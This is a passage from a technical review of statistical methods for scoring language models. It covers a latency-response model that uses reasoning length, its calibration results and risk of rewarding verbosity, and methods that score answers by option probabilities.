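The ranking procedure of Balkır and colleagues checks neighbouring pairs after every answer and does not correct for either problem. Its 99% accuracy suggests that this did little harm in their experiment, probably because the budget allowed only about 20 answers per model. With more answers, the procedure would have more opportunities to separate equally good models by chance.

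### Learning from the length of the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of this text may carry information about ability. The latency-response model, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapted from research on how long people take over test questions, uses both the answer and the length. It gives each language model an ability θ and a speed τ:

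P(correct) = Φ(a(θ − b))

log(length) = ω − φτ + random error

Here ω is the typical log-length of the reasoning on an item, and φ measures how strongly length on that item depends on speed. Ability and speed have a correlation ρ across language models. If ρ is strongly negative, a model that reasons at length is probably strong, so length helps to estimate its ability.

In a long test, the precision of the ability estimate, meaning one over its variance, is approximately

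1 / (1 − ρ²) + I(θ)

Without the lengths, the first term would be 1, the contribution of a standard normal prior. A correlation of −0.8 raises it to 2.78. This lowers the SE from 0.58 to 0.46 when the answers provide information of 2, but only from 0.29 to 0.27 when they provide 11.1. Length therefore helps mainly in short tests, because its contribution doesn't grow with the number of items.

Xu and colleagues collected answers to four sets of competition mathematics problems from more than 80 open models, testing most of them with two kinds of prompt. Stronger models reasoned for longer, and the correlation between ability and reasoning length was strongest on the hardest problems. On held-out questions, the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual result was 0.183 with the new response model and 0.269 with an ordinary one. In an adaptive test that began with ten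 common questions, the new response model's estimates were also closer to its estimates from the full question bank at most test lengths.

Better calibration probably improved the predictions more than the extra precision in ability did, since each prediction already drew on about 80 answers. With only 50 calibration models, the ordinary method produced unusable item parameters, while the lengths kept the new model's estimates within bounds. With 75 or more, the two methods performed about equally well. Priors on the item parameters also prevent such extreme estimates, but this comparison didn't include them.

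A score that uses length can also reward a model for writing more. On one set of 30 problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 15 with an average of 5,168 tokens (word fragments). The related Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct solved 14 with an average of 5,922, yet the latency-response model ranked it higher. A developer could exploit this by training a model to reason at greater length, and a new model that solves problems more concisely would be penalised. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models produce long but mistaken reasoning, which breaks the assumed link between length and ability. Length may be useful for calibrating items or choosing the next one, but a published score is easier to defend if it is based only on the answers.

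### Learning from answer probabilities

The method of Takayama and Shimizu, which scores a multiple-choice answer by the probability q of the correct option, adds for each item

q log μ + (1 − q) log(1 − μ)

to the quantity that it maximises, where μ is the value predicted by the two-parameter model. If q is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary log-likelihood, so models with and without available probabilities can share one scale. The pull on the ability estimate is proportional to a(q − μ). For an item with a discrimination of 1.5 and a predicted value of 0.5, a correct answer pulls upwards by 0.75, while a probability of 0.6 pulls by only 0.15.

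Probabilities should vary less than right-or-wrong answers with the same average, so a test that uses them should need fewer items for the same precision. The ordinary standard error formula doesn't reflect this gain, because it assumes the variance of a right-or-wrong answer. Takayama and Shimizu calculate standard errors from the observed scatter. They don't run an adaptive test. Such a test would also need a new stopping rule based on these standard errors.

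Combining probability scores with 0/1 scores can make the results worse. In simulations that began with 100 models scored by probability, adding models scored 0 or 1 initially increased the errors in the item parameters, because the method gives noisy and precise observations equal weight. For 22 real models with both kinds of data on MMLU, Takayama and Shimizu reported larger standard errors in the ability estimates when they used both than when they used the probabilities alone. Weighting each observation by its precision should solve this.

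*Every Wrong Answer Counts* uses the probabilities of all the answer options and gives each option its own response curve. In its example, "Saturn" is a wrong answer that reflects partial knowledge, and scoring it 0 discards that information.

Access limits both approaches. Some companies don't reveal answer probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability for each option at the start. Evaluators of today's reasoning models will therefore often have only the final answers. In the MMLU data, 57 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, had only right-or-wrong results. The method of Takayama and Shimizu can place such models on the common scale, but it doesn't make their scores more precise.
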